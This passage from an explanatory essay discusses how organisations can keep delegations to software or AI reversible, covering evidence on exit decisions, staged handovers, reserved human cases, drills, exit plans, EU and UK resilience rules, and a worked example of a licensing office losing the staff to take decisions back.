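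That is strong evidence of hysteresis, but managers who hated change would produce the same pattern. Volatility is the better test, because the model predicts that owners will keep an open mine going longer when the gold price is more volatile, and ordinary profit calculations don't. Moel and Tufano found this effect, but it was small. A typical increase in volatility raised the chance that an open mine stayed open from 91.5% to 94.0%. They also found that a firm was more likely to keep a mine open if its other mines had low costs, a factor the model doesn't include. Perhaps profits elsewhere make it easier for managers to avoid a painful closure.

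O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, found that uncertainty discourages firms from leaving an industry only when the costs of entering and leaving it are sizeable. This fits the model well, since the two thresholds differ only when there are such costs. Slade (2018), however, found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment in copper mines and lowered the price at which many mines were worth opening, the opposite of what the hospital group's thresholds suggest. One possible reason is that a mine takes years to build, so an owner who waits to see a boom before building will have nothing to sell when it arrives. The same could be true of a delegation that takes years to set up.

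Experiments can test the thresholds more directly because the researcher knows the probabilities. In *Inertia in disinvestment decisions*, Musshoff, Odening and colleagues (2013) asked 63 German farmers to decide when to give up an imaginary project in exchange for a fixed sum. Each farmer played 20 rounds of up to ten periods, in which the project's income went up or down at random. The table compares the farmers' choices with two rules, one that ignores the value of waiting for news and one that takes it into account.

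| | Average period of giving up | Share of decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary present value | 0.4 | 8.1% |
| Option model | 4.4 | 26.1% |
| What the farmers did | 6.2 | |

The option model did much better than ordinary present value, which was about as accurate as picking a period at random. But the option model was still wrong nearly three times out of four, mostly because the farmers quit later than it predicted. As the model predicts, they put up with lower incomes before quitting when income was more volatile. They could have done this without solving any equations, since Musshoff and colleagues showed that people who simply quit after two losses in a row would have differed from the model by similar amounts.

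Researchers disagree about why people hold on beyond even the model's lower threshold. Hey and Mari gave 74 people a similar task in *Do People Disinvest Optimally?* and concluded that many were averse to risk and few were short-sighted. The farmers' results point the other way on risk, because those who avoided risk in a separate lottery gave up earlier. The lottery is the more independent test, since Hey and Mari inferred risk aversion from the same decisions they were trying to explain, which makes a good fit easier to get. In theory, risk aversion can speed up or delay giving up, depending on whether people care about each payment separately or about the total.

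*A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2007) reports an experiment on the decision to start, in which 69 people each chose when to invest in 80 rounds. In the version where the best policy required the least waiting, people on average invested close to the best point. They had far more practice than most principals, who may delegate a given decision only once.

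*Equity stakes and exit* offers an explanation for late withdrawal. In this laboratory experiment, some participants owned a share in a failing venture and had the right to close it. They chose nearly the best moment to close it given what they believed about its prospects, but owning a stake had distorted those beliefs. Similarly, a manager who has staked his reputation on a contractor could apply the model's threshold of 0.65 correctly and still withdraw too late, because he estimates the benefit at 0.8 when it is really 0.5.

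## How to keep a delegation reversible

The hospital group treated its reversal cost as fixed, but a principal can keep that cost down by preparing early. David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people seldom do. While a technology is new, they can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time people find out, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car, according to Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 people could still have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now that everyone knows about the pollution, too much else depends on cars.

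Collingridge thought early forecasts were hopeless, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can find and fix a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage in the meantime. If they can't tell what a correction would cost, they should choose the option with the lowest fixed costs. By this advice, a bank should try out lending software in a few branches on a monthly contract before considering a ten-year contract for all of them.

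Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that someone who can't predict the mistakes can't know how much to spend on it. The housing association's figures support him. If the software has a 0.4 chance of failing, cutting the reversal cost from £40,000 to £10,000 raises the value of the association's best choice from £6,000 to £12,000, so it should pay up to £6,000 for the cut. If the chance is 0.1, the same cut is worth only £2,000. A rough estimate of the risk is therefore enough to set a budget, even if nobody knows exactly what will go wrong.

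### What each measure preserves

Many measures that people recommend for keeping control only make it easier to change suppliers.

| Measure | Does it preserve switching? | Does it preserve resumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating in stages | Yes, while little depends on the delegate | Yes, as long as the staff stay |
| Running the old process in parallel | Yes | Yes, while it lasts |
| Reserving real cases for people | Slightly, because staff can judge a new delegate | Yes |
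| Drills with the delegate switched off | Only if staff practise moving to another delegate | Yes, by testing it |
| An exit plan | Usually | Only if it names people who can decide |
| A second delegate | Yes | No |
| An expiry date | It gives the principal a chance to leave | It gives the principal a chance to leave |

### Stages and parallel running

In staged delegation, the principal hands over a small share of the decisions, checks the results, and continues only if they meet a standard it wrote down beforehand. Bergen describes introducing any new technology as an experiment on society, because people learn about many of its side effects only by using it. Staging keeps the experiment small while the principal is learning the most, but it delays the benefits.

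Each stage has to last long enough for mistakes to show. A bank that starts its lending software on 10% of applications and doubles the share every three months will hand all of them to the software within a year, before most of the bad loans have gone wrong. Stages also fail when the next one starts on a fixed date regardless of results, as happened with Canada's layoffs of pay advisers. The principal should make staff cuts depend on results too, and schedule them at least one stage after the handover of cases.

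Leaving a delegate may also need to happen in stages. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved about five million customers from the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to new ones, nearly all of them in one weekend. Up to 1.9 million people couldn't get into their accounts, and TSB didn't return to normal until December.

In parallel running, people go on deciding the same cases as the delegate, so the principal can compare the results and return to the old arrangement overnight. It gives more protection than any other measure in the table, but the principal pays for every decision twice. If the bank's ten original loan officers earned £60,000 each, keeping them on for a year would cost £600,000. The comparison is worth little if the officers see the software's answer first, because many will copy it. The principal may also stop too soon. A payroll office that compares two systems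 from May to August won't learn how the new one handles the end of the tax year.

### Reserved cases

When the parallel run ends, the principal can reserve a random share of real cases for people to decide without the delegate. This keeps them in practice and measures their skill. In choosing the size of the share, it makes more sense to start from the number of people the principal would need after revocation than from the simulated benefit of 20% unaided practice, which is a poor guide.

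The bank that receives 200 applications a day would need 25 officers to decide them all. Suppose an officer has to decide 40 a month to stay in practice. Then 25 officers need 1,000 a month, which is 24% of the total. The bank's six full-time officers could also decide 24%, so keeping 25 people in practice would take the same amount of work. But if the software stopped, a bank with six full-time officers would be 19 short, while a bank with 25 people who each spend a quarter of their time on lending could take over all the decisions the next morning, provided their other work can wait.

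This arrangement is easy to undermine. Managers may keep the simple cases for people, officers may look up the software's score before deciding, and a busy team may temporarily pass its share to the software. The bank should therefore let a computer pick the cases at random and hide the score until the officer has recorded a decision.

### Drills with the delegate switched off

A drill tests the parts of a reversal that reserved cases leave out, such as whether staff can find the forms, whether the phone lines can handle the calls and who else depended on the delegate. It should surprise the staff, but the person who can call it off should know about it in advance. New York City's health department ran surprise drills in 2016, sending actors into 49 emergency departments to describe symptoms of measles or a dangerous respiratory virus. Staff masked and isolated the patient in only about four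 out of five of the 95 drills. These drills didn't involve delegation, but they show that surprise drills can find failures that aren't visible in written procedures.

Drills delay work and can harm people, so they should start small and at quiet times. A good time to run one is soon after an update, because updates can cause failures. Debrecen Sun's *Upgrading Banks' Capacity to Manage Digital Risks* (2026), which summarises an article by a banking supervisor, attributes 38% of the major IT incidents that banks reported in 2025 to changes to IT systems.

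Short drills can make a long interruption look easier to survive than it is. If the bank's six officers work without the software for a day, they fall 152 applications behind, and the software clears the backlog the next morning. After a month without it, they would be more than 3,000 behind. An hour-long drill is enough to find out who depends on the delegate, but the principal can't claim that it would survive an interruption much longer than the ones it has practised.

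### Exit plans and second delegates

An exit plan sets out who would do what if the delegate failed or had to go. It takes little effort to write and saves the principal from having to work everything out during a crisis. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, reporting the views of a firm called Copla, gives a sensible test, which is that the institution should be able to end or move the service within the time that the work depending on it can wait. Plans fail when nobody has tried them, or when they assume that the delegate will help with its own removal, which a bankrupt delegate can't do.

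A principal can switch delegates quickly if a second one already does a steady share of the work. The Pentagon's technology chief drew this lesson from relying on one AI supplier. However, the principal has to pay for two contracts and two sets of connections. It may also find it harder to take the work back, because a manager with two suppliers will be more willing to let the last loan officers go.

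Two delegates can also fail together if they rely on the same company. *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025), the European Central Bank's analysis of the contracts of the large banks it supervises, found an average of four subcontractors per contract. Half of the banks' total outsourcing budget went to 30 outside providers. A principal should ask both delegates for the names of their subcontractors before counting the second delegate as protection.

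### Expiry dates

With an expiry date, a delegation ends unless the principal renews it, so its supporters have to make their case again. By contrast, the governments Scharpf studied were stuck with farm policies that continued until everyone agreed to end them. However, the principal has to review the delegation every few years, and a delegate that may be gone in three years has less reason to invest.

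Legislatures have long used clauses that make powers expire unless they are renewed. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and gave the other two a new expiry date. It renewed those two repeatedly until March 2020, when they lapsed because the two chambers couldn't agree. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was meant to last six months, but Parliament kept some version of it in force until a permanent law replaced it more than 25 years later.

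Those are famous cases, and fear of terrorism makes renewal more likely. American states have also passed laws that put expiry dates on ordinary agencies. The campaign group Common Cause surveyed the results in 1982 and reported that states had closed nearly one in five of the roughly 1,500 agencies they had reviewed, changed about a third, and renewed a little under half with almost no changes. Common Cause had promoted these laws, so it had a reason to present them as a success. Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) found that 36 states had adopted such laws and about a third of those states had since repealed or suspended them.

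Expiry dates do sometimes end delegations, but the people deciding on renewal need a real alternative. If a ministry's contract with its delegate expires in June and nobody else can do the work, the minister will renew it whatever the review finds. By holding a drill without the delegate a few months before the date, the minister could find out whether there is an alternative and still have some time to create one if there isn't.

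### What EU and UK rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, available on EUR-Lex) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers digital services from outside suppliers, with the strictest rules for services that support a "critical or important" function. Before signing a contract for such a service, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. The contract must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the firm moves to another supplier or brings the service in-house. The firm must also have an exit strategy that lets it leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving customers a worse service, and it must test its exit plan "sufficiently" and review it periodically.

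Because the requirement says "or", a firm can comply by planning only to switch suppliers. Even bringing the service in-house may not mean taking back the decision. If a bank moves its lending software from a supplier's computers to its own, software still decides who gets a loan.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, requires each firm to set an impact tolerance for every important service. This is the most disruption the firm could accept, and time must be one of the measures. It is close to a tolerable interruption, except that the regulator also wants firms to consider harm to the financial system. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible conditions. In a separate statement on outsourcing, in effect since March 2022, the regulator asks firms for a "stressed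 exit" plan for leaving a supplier suddenly, for example because it has gone bankrupt. Firms can plan to switch to another supplier, bring the work back in-house or use any other workable method.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of cloud services in every industry a right to switch suppliers. A supplier can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, suppliers can't charge for switching. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting some older contracts, mainly those for custom-made services and those with smaller suppliers. Customers may also move their data to their own computers, but the Act doesn't ensure that they have staff who know how to use it.

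All three sets of rules concern the supply of services, so they reasonably leave out human judgment, but a bank that meets all of them may still be unable to decide a mortgage application without software.

### Whether anyone tests the plans

The evidence on exit plans comes mostly from banks, and much of it is from before DORA applied. In the ECB's *IT and cybersecurity risks* (2024), 21% of banks reported weaknesses in designing or carrying out contingency and exit plans, up from 19% in its survey a year earlier. Banks have little reason to exaggerate their failings to a supervisor, so the true share is probably higher. Inspectors who visited banks consistently found problems with how they developed and regularly tested exit strategies, and at some banks they found no recovery tests.

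Banks also told the ECB that, at the end of 2023, 82% of the critical functions they had outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80% a year earlier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house, so about 78% of the total could not easily be moved either way. The banks made these judgments themselves, and "difficult" covers a wide range, but it is hard to see how a bank could leave such a supplier without disruption, as DORA requires.

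Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026) summarises what Malta's financial regulator found in 2025, DORA's first year. Firms had generally improved their testing, but some didn't test all the systems behind their critical functions every year, and some had no formal contract with a supplier.

DORA also makes certain banks undergo a simulated cyberattack every three years, and authorities have told around 80 banking groups to prepare for one, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). These simulations test a bank's defences but don't show whether its staff could work without a supplier. Libnanews' *Banks* reports that the European Central Bank's priorities for 2027 to 2029, published on 19 November 2026, include a review of how far banks depend on cloud suppliers and whether they could keep critical functions going without them.

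All of this evidence is about whether firms prepare, and there is much less on whether preparation works. To find out, researchers would have to compare firms that had tested their plans before losing a supplier with similar firms that lost one without having tested theirs.

### When the machine decides better

Suppose the bank's software is wrong about 4% of applicants and its loan officers are wrong about 7%. If the bank reserves 24% of its 50,000 yearly applications for loan officers, 12,000 applicants get the less accurate decision-maker without having agreed to it, and about 360 more of them a year get the wrong answer. If a hospital did the same, the extra mistakes might be missed cancers.

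The bank could defend the practice as insurance. If the software failed for three months, 12,500 people would apply during that time. Practised officers would decide about 875 of those applications wrongly, while a bank without officers would leave all 12,500 unanswered. If a missing answer is as bad as a wrong one, the reserved cases spare about 11,600 people a bad outcome in each such failure, which justifies the 360 extra errors a year if failures happen more often than about once every 32 years. This is a good argument for a bank with unreliable software, but a weaker one for a hospital that could send its patients elsewhere during a failure. Choosing the cases at random spreads the risk fairly, but the people exposed to it still haven't consented.

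To keep the skill without harming anyone, staff can practise on old cases, as pilots do in simulators, and the principal can include rare emergencies that real work might not produce for years. But the right answer to an old case is often unknown. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so officers can't check whether those refusals were right. People may also try less hard when nothing depends on the result.

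Another possibility is to reserve for people only the cases where a mistake does little harm. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, for instance when their workload was low. An error in clear weather is easy to correct, and the autopilot is still available. But low-stakes cases are often easy, and a calm flight on a familiar route gives little practice at the mental work that the pilots Casner studied found hard.

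Double reading avoids much of the conflict. A person decides each case first without help, the machine decides separately, and someone looks again if the two disagree. Many European breast screening programmes already have two radiologists read every X-ray, so AI can replace one of them. Karin Dembrower and colleagues tried this on 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital and reported in 2023 that one radiologist and AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The women lost nothing by having a person read their X-rays, and the radiologist stayed in practice.

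Double reading saves little labour, so it suits important decisions better than minor ones. It can't work where a machine decides in a second and the decision has to take effect at once. The person may relax, expecting the machine to catch any mistakes. And if the machine's decision always stands when the two disagree, the person soon has no reason to think hard about the case.

None of these replies helps if the machine is far better than any person could be, because the principal's staff can't match it however much they practise. The principal can set a lower standard for emergencies and keep people able to meet it, or admit that from now on it will only be able to switch. Either may be reasonable, but it should choose before it delegates.

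### Warning signs

Postponed drills are often the earliest sign of trouble. One delay may have a good reason, such as an office move, but a department that postpones twice is probably worried about the result. The principal should run a smaller drill within a month, perhaps with one team for one morning. Until a full drill succeeds, the principal should assume that it has crossed the capability threshold.

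If the last person who can do the work unaided is close to retirement, the principal has to act well before the retirement date. At the bank, a new officer can't train anyone else for 18 months, so a successor should start at least 18 months before the last trainer leaves. If it is too late for that, the bank can offer the trainer part-time work or hire a loan officer from a competitor while competitors still have them.

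A long period without challenges to the delegate's output is as hard to interpret as the restaurant owner's four years without changing an order. The bank can test whether its officers still notice mistakes by adding 20 deliberately wrong decisions to a week's work, counting how many the officers challenge, and making sure none reach applicants. If the officers miss most of them, their approval is only a formality. They should then go back to deciding reserved cases themselves, and the bank should have someone from outside check the software until the officers can do so again.

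The fallback may also be cut from the budget, usually because it cost money all year and nobody used it. Whoever proposes the cut should have to state how long restoring the fallback would take, and the person who would be in charge during a failure should have to agree. Paying for the fallback out of the savings from the delegation also helps. If software saves £1 million a year and keeping people in practice costs £200,000, the manager would then have to report a saving of £800,000, and couldn't present cutting that practice as a new saving without admitting what it was for.

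## A complete assessment worked with numbers

The licensing office in this example and all its figures are invented. The office issues the licences that electricians, crane operators and care workers need to work. Its 60 officers decided every application in year 0. The office then handed the decisions to an automated system and stopped replacing most of the officers who left. Five years later, an assessor wants to know whether the office could take the decisions back.

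A quarter of the applications are urgent, for instance because a crane operator's licence runs out on Friday. If the system stopped, people would have to decide those cases straight away. The rest could wait, but full service would have to resume within three months. The office set both requirements before the assessor asked for any staffing figures.

The assessor can determine in ten minutes who may withdraw the delegation. By law, the office's director may switch the system off at any time, without notice or anyone else's consent.

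### Five years of staffing figures

To judge whether the skill survives, the assessor calculates the office's unaided capacity, which is the number of cases its officers could decide in a year without the system.

| Year | Cases | Urgent cases | Officers | Unaided decisions per officer | Unaided capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120,000 | 30,000 | 60 | 2,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 | 132,000 | 33,000 | 45 | 1,900 | 85,500 |
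| 2 | 144,000 | 36,000 | 33 | 1,800 | 59,400 |
| 3 | 156,000 | 39,000 | 24 | 1,700 | 40,800 |
| 4 | 168,000 | 42,000 | 18 | 1,600 | 28,800 |
| 5 | 180,000 | 45,000 | 15 | 1,500 | 22,500 |

In year 3, the officers could decide 40,800 cases, just above the 39,000 urgent ones. Two resignations that year would have left them unable to cover the urgent cases. In year 4, they could decide only 28,800 of the 42,000 urgent cases. The office had lost the ability to cover them all, although the law hadn't changed and nobody had recorded a decision to give that ability up.

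Real offices also lose people this way. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the resources to do it (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). That is one official's view, and he wanted tight limits on what AI could do unsupervised.

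The licensing office's main problem is that officers left. If all 60 had stayed and slowed to 1,500 decisions each a year, they could still decide 90,000 cases, twice the number of urgent ones. The 15 who remain couldn't decide all the urgent cases even at their original speed, so a refresher course wouldn't solve the problem.

The officers' speed does affect when the office crossed the line. If officers in year 3 had managed fewer than 1,625 decisions each instead of 1,700, the office would already have been unable to cover its urgent cases. The assessor can't take the rate of decline from published research. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a review, found no single period after which surgical skills fade, because the period depends on the task and other factors. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76% of the speed they had gained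 in training, but results for stitching under a microscope are a poor guide to how skill at judging licence applications declines. The office therefore has to measure its own officers' speed and accuracy on reserved cases.

The assessor also has to find out what now depends on the system. Applying online takes ten minutes, and the number of applications has grown by half. Even if all 60 original officers returned at full speed, they could decide only two thirds of the cases. Employers now check licences online every morning, so an applicant whose decision is late loses work sooner than before.

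### How long full service would take to restore

In year 5, the office would need 90 fully skilled officers to decide 180,000 cases. Training takes nine months, and each officer can train two people at a time while still deciding cases. The 15 remaining officers could train 30 people, which would make 45 officers after nine months. Those 45 could then train another 45, so the office would have 90 after eighteen months, which is six times the tolerable interruption.

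The same calculation works for every year. It assumes that the office can't hire experienced officers, that nobody leaves, and that officers regain their full speed while the recruits train.

| Year | Officers in post | Officers needed for full service | Restoration time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | None |
| 1 | 45 | 66 | 9 months |
| 2 | 33 | 72 | 9 months |
| 3 | 24 | 78 | 18 months |
| 4 | 18 | 84 | 18 months |
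| 5 | 15 | 90 | 18 months |

By year 1, the office had crossed the capability threshold for full service. It still had three quarters of its officers, more than enough to cover its urgent cases, but filling any shortage takes at least nine months.

If the system stopped in year 5, about half the urgent applicants would get no answer during the first nine months. By the eighteenth month, the office would have a backlog of roughly 186,000 cases. Its 90 officers could never clear the backlog, because they would only just keep up with new applications. The office could have trained 135 officers by then instead of 90, but even they would need about two more years to clear it.

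A planned withdrawal would go much better, because the office could leave the system running for eighteen months while it trained people, then switch it off and resume making the decisions itself the next morning. At $90,000 a year for each recruit, trainees included, this would cost about $7.1 million in wages before the switch. So the office can still take its decisions back if it can choose the date and keep the system running until then, but not at short notice.

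### The price of covering the urgent cases

As a fallback, the office most needs enough practised people to decide the urgent cases from the first day. If officers who regularly decide reserved cases can each manage 1,700 cases a year, 27 of them could decide 45,900, just above the 45,000 required. The office would need 12 more officers than it has, which would cost $1.08 million a year. The system saves the wages of 75 officers, or $6.75 million a year before its own running costs, so the fallback would use about 16% of that saving.

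Suppose that a failed withdrawal, in which the system stops and urgent cases go undecided, would cost $60 million. The extra officers then pay for themselves if the yearly probability of such a failure is above

1.08 / 60 = 1.8%,

or about once in 56 years. This assumes that covering the urgent cases prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only half, the probability would have to be above 3.6%.

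Nobody can look up that probability, but sudden stops do happen. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days later, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept working, so many customers could probably switch to one.

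A 19-day stop would leave the licensing office with about 1,200 undecided urgent cases, which would surely cost much less than $60 million, so the assessor should estimate short and long stops separately. If each year has a 5% chance of a short stop that costs $5 million and a 1% chance of a long one that costs $60 million, the expected loss is $850,000 a year, and the extra officers wouldn't be worth their wages. If the chance of a short stop were 10%, the expected loss would be $1.1 million a year, and the officers would be just worth their wages.

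Even with 27 practised officers, the office would need eighteen months to restore full service, because 27 officers and 54 trainees make only 81. Three more practised officers would cut that time to nine months for another $270,000 a year. They would be good value if a long interruption to ordinary cases is also expensive.

In the mid-2000s, Texas hired a group led by the consulting firm Accenture to help decide who qualified for public benefits. When the new arrangement fell behind schedule, the state kept 1,000 staff it had expected to lay off and put another $56.1 million into the existing system, The Austin Chronicle reported. The extra money for this fallback was about a tenth of the contract's value, which CWA's *Accenture Deal Dead; Local Looks to Rebuild Texas Social Services* gives as $543 million over five years. The state later ended the contract, which would probably have been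 much harder if it had already laid off those staff.

### Two assumptions that could change the verdict

The training time may be an overestimate. Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, gives new decision makers a nine-week initial course followed by mentoring and further training, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Sheffield asks about training for asylum application caseworkers* (2026). If nine weeks were enough for the licensing office too, its 15 officers could restore full service in eighteen weeks, which is still longer than three months. With 30 practised officers it would take nine weeks, and the office could safely undo the delegation at any time, for an extra $1.35 million a year in wages.

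The Home Office's experience suggests that the initial course isn't enough. In 2023 it estimated that a caseworker could take six months to become fully effective. It also quickly recruited over 800 decision makers that year. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, found that the Home Office had compressed their training and hadn't tested applicants for the skills the job required. In his office's survey, 44% of decision makers said they had received no mentoring. His inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 met the quality standard, while the Home Office put the figure at 62%. Both are below the 75% target. An office that reaches 90 officers in this way has restored the number of decisions but not their standard, so it hasn't reached resumption.

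New staff may also leave. Tuckett puts yearly attrition among asylum decision makers at 42.2% between April 2024 and May 2025, and says they typically left after about 11 months. At a similar rate, the licensing office would lose roughly three in ten of its officers and trainees during each nine-month round of training. It would have 31 officers after nine months and 65 after eighteen, and reach 90 only after 27 months. Asylum work is much harder and more distressing than licensing, so the office's attrition rate would probably be lower, but the assessor should ask how many of its last recruits are still there.

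The share of urgent cases matters just as much. The table shows what happens if it changes while everything else stays the same.

| Share of cases that are urgent | Last year in which officers could cover them | Extra officers needed in year 5 | Yearly cost | Worth paying if the yearly probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | Year 5 | None | None | – |
| A quarter | Year 3 | 12 | $1.08 million | 1.8% |
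| A third | Year 2 | 21 | $1.89 million | 3.15% |

If only a tenth of cases are urgent, the office can still cover them without hiring anyone. A manager who wants to avoid the expense of hiring therefore has a reason to call fewer cases urgent. The assessor can guard against this with a rule that the manager can't easily bend, such as counting as urgent every application from someone whose current licence expires within a week.

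### Verdicts the assessor could get wrong

A lawyer would probably call the delegation reversible in all six years, because the director always had the right to switch off the system. But by year 5, switching it off would leave half the urgent applicants without an answer.

Even if a second supplier could take over within two weeks, the office would still be unable to decide the cases itself. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* reports that when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude in 2026, the State Department replaced it in its internal chatbot with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that about 100 Treasury engineers moved to other companies' AI coding tools, and that a spokesman said the move had gone easily. Neither department had to find out whether its staff could do the same work without AI.

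The assessor should still include the second supplier in the calculation, because if it cuts the yearly probability of a failed withdrawal from 3% to 1%, the 12 extra officers are no longer worth their wages. But a second supplier wouldn't help if a court ruled that only people may refuse a licence, so the assessor has to ask what could stop the system.

A count of officers can also easily include people who can't do the job. In April 2023, the Home Office had about 1,270 asylum caseworkers, but only about 640 of them were deciding claims, and only about 140 of those were fully trained and working independently, according to the National Audit Office's *The asylum and protection transformation programme* (2023). The caseworkers who weren't deciding claims were in training, supporting new recruits or away for reasons such as long-term sickness.

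If an assessor assumed that every officer at the licensing office could still decide 2,000 cases a year, they would recommend 23 officers for the urgent cases instead of 27. At 1,700 decisions each, those 23 would leave 5,900 urgent applicants a year without an answer. The error would be worse if some of the 15 officers had spent the past five years only answering the phone. If just five could still decide cases unaided and train others, the office would have 15 practised officers after nine months and 45 after eighteen, and would need 27 months to reach 90.
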